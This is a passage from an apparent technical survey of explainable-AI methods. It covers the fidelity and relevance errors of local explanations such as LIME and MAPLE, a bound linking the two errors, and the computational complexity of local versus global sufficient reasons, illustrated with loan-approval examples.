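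Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy. They altered the features that each explanation ranked least important and measured how much the output changed, counting a small change as a success. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. Which method wins therefore depends on how the test alters the inputs.

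### Bounding the error among matching inputs

An applicant may receive an explanation based on two features, while other applicants who match on those features get a different decision. Koriche and colleagues, who tested LIME and MAPLE in this setting, define the relevance error as the fraction of matching applicants who get a different decision. In one of their examples, the bank approves an applicant with an income of at least 65,000 and a debt ratio of at most 30%. If the bank refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

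They extend this idea to linear explanations of yes-or-no features, coded as 1 and −1. An explanation w has at most k non-zero weights, and its output at x must equal the black-box model's output, so w·x = f(x). The relevance error is

R(w) = E[(f(z) − f(x))² / 4], over copies z with w·z = w·x

With labels of 1 and −1, this is the share of matching copies that get a different label.

Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is intractable for neural networks. With 100 features and k = 5, there are about 75 million sets of five features to consider, and an exact calculation for each set may have to count the labels of an enormous number of matching copies. Koriche and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for NP^PP, a class that combines the difficulties of searching and counting.

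The fidelity error F(w) is much easier to estimate, because it averages (w·z − f(z))²/4 over all the copies and not only the matching ones. It also limits the relevance error. On the matching copies, w·z equals f(x), so the two errors are the same there. If the matching copies make up a share P of the total, then

F(w) ≥ P · R(w), so R(w) ≤ F(w)/P

This is the e/p bound again, with the matching copies as the neighbourhood. Koriche and colleagues can also calculate a minimum for P. Their copies flip each feature independently with probability 1/(1 + e^c), where a larger c keeps them closer to x. The chance that all k features in the explanation stay unchanged is then at least (1 + e^(−c))^(−k), which gives

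R(w) ≤ (1 + e^(−c))^k · F(w)

| c | Features flipped in a typical copy | Largest ratio of relevance error to fidelity error, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 32 |
| 1 | 27% | 4.8 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.3 |

With c = 2 and a fidelity error of 0.02, the relevance error is therefore at most 0.038. Unlike the guarantees that average over inputs, this bound holds for the particular x. It still depends on which copies the analyst generated, and a large c tightens it by restricting it to copies that barely differ from x.

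The bound works in only one direction, because an explanation can be right about all the matching copies and still have a high fidelity error if it is wrong about the rest. An analyst who minimises fidelity error may therefore reject a good explanation. The bound also doesn't cover LIME's explanations, which don't have to reproduce f(x). In Koriche and colleagues' tests, LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their own methods, but its relevance error was consistently higher.

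Blanc, Lange and Tan have a related result for decision trees. If a surrogate tree rarely disagrees with the black-box model, the path for a randomly drawn input is likely to have a low relevance error. The result doesn't guarantee this for every input, so the error could still be high for an applicant with an unusual record.

### The cost of an exact guarantee

If the features in a sufficient reason keep their values, the prediction can't change, whatever values the other features take. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) compares how hard it is to compute the smallest sufficient reason for one input with how hard it is to compute a global version. A global sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the prediction for every input.

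If a bank approves only applicants who earn above 50 and are under 60, then income and age are each a sufficient reason to refuse a 65-year-old earning 40. The only global sufficient reason is income and age together, because some decisions depend on income and others on age.

| Model | Smallest reason for one input | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
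| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

Computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder. So for trees and neural networks, the global problem is easier than the local one.

Every model has exactly one minimal global reason. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time, in any order. A single input, however, can have a huge number of minimal reasons. If a bank approves anyone who meets at least 11 of 21 conditions, an applicant who meets all 21 has 352,716 minimal reasons, because any 11 conditions are enough. For a single input, removing features one at a time still finds a minimal reason, but in other models it may not be the smallest one.

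For a linear classifier, each feature's contribution to one prediction is its weight times its value, so an algorithm can take the largest contributions first. In the global problem, the feature values aren't fixed, so an algorithm has to cover all possible inputs.

The global reason is also less useful to an applicant. In the example with 21 conditions, it contains all 21 features and doesn't explain any particular approval. Bassan and colleagues compare how much computation the two kinds of reason require, but they don't compare how much a reader learns from them.

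These results describe the worst case as models grow, and small surrogates can avoid it. A tree of depth three tests at most seven features, so an analyst can check all the subsets, at most 128, and find the smallest reason for the tree's prediction on any input. If the tree is a surrogate that disagrees with the black-box model on a share e of all inputs, and a share p of all inputs match the reason, then the black-box model's prediction can differ from the tree's on up to e/p of the matching inputs.
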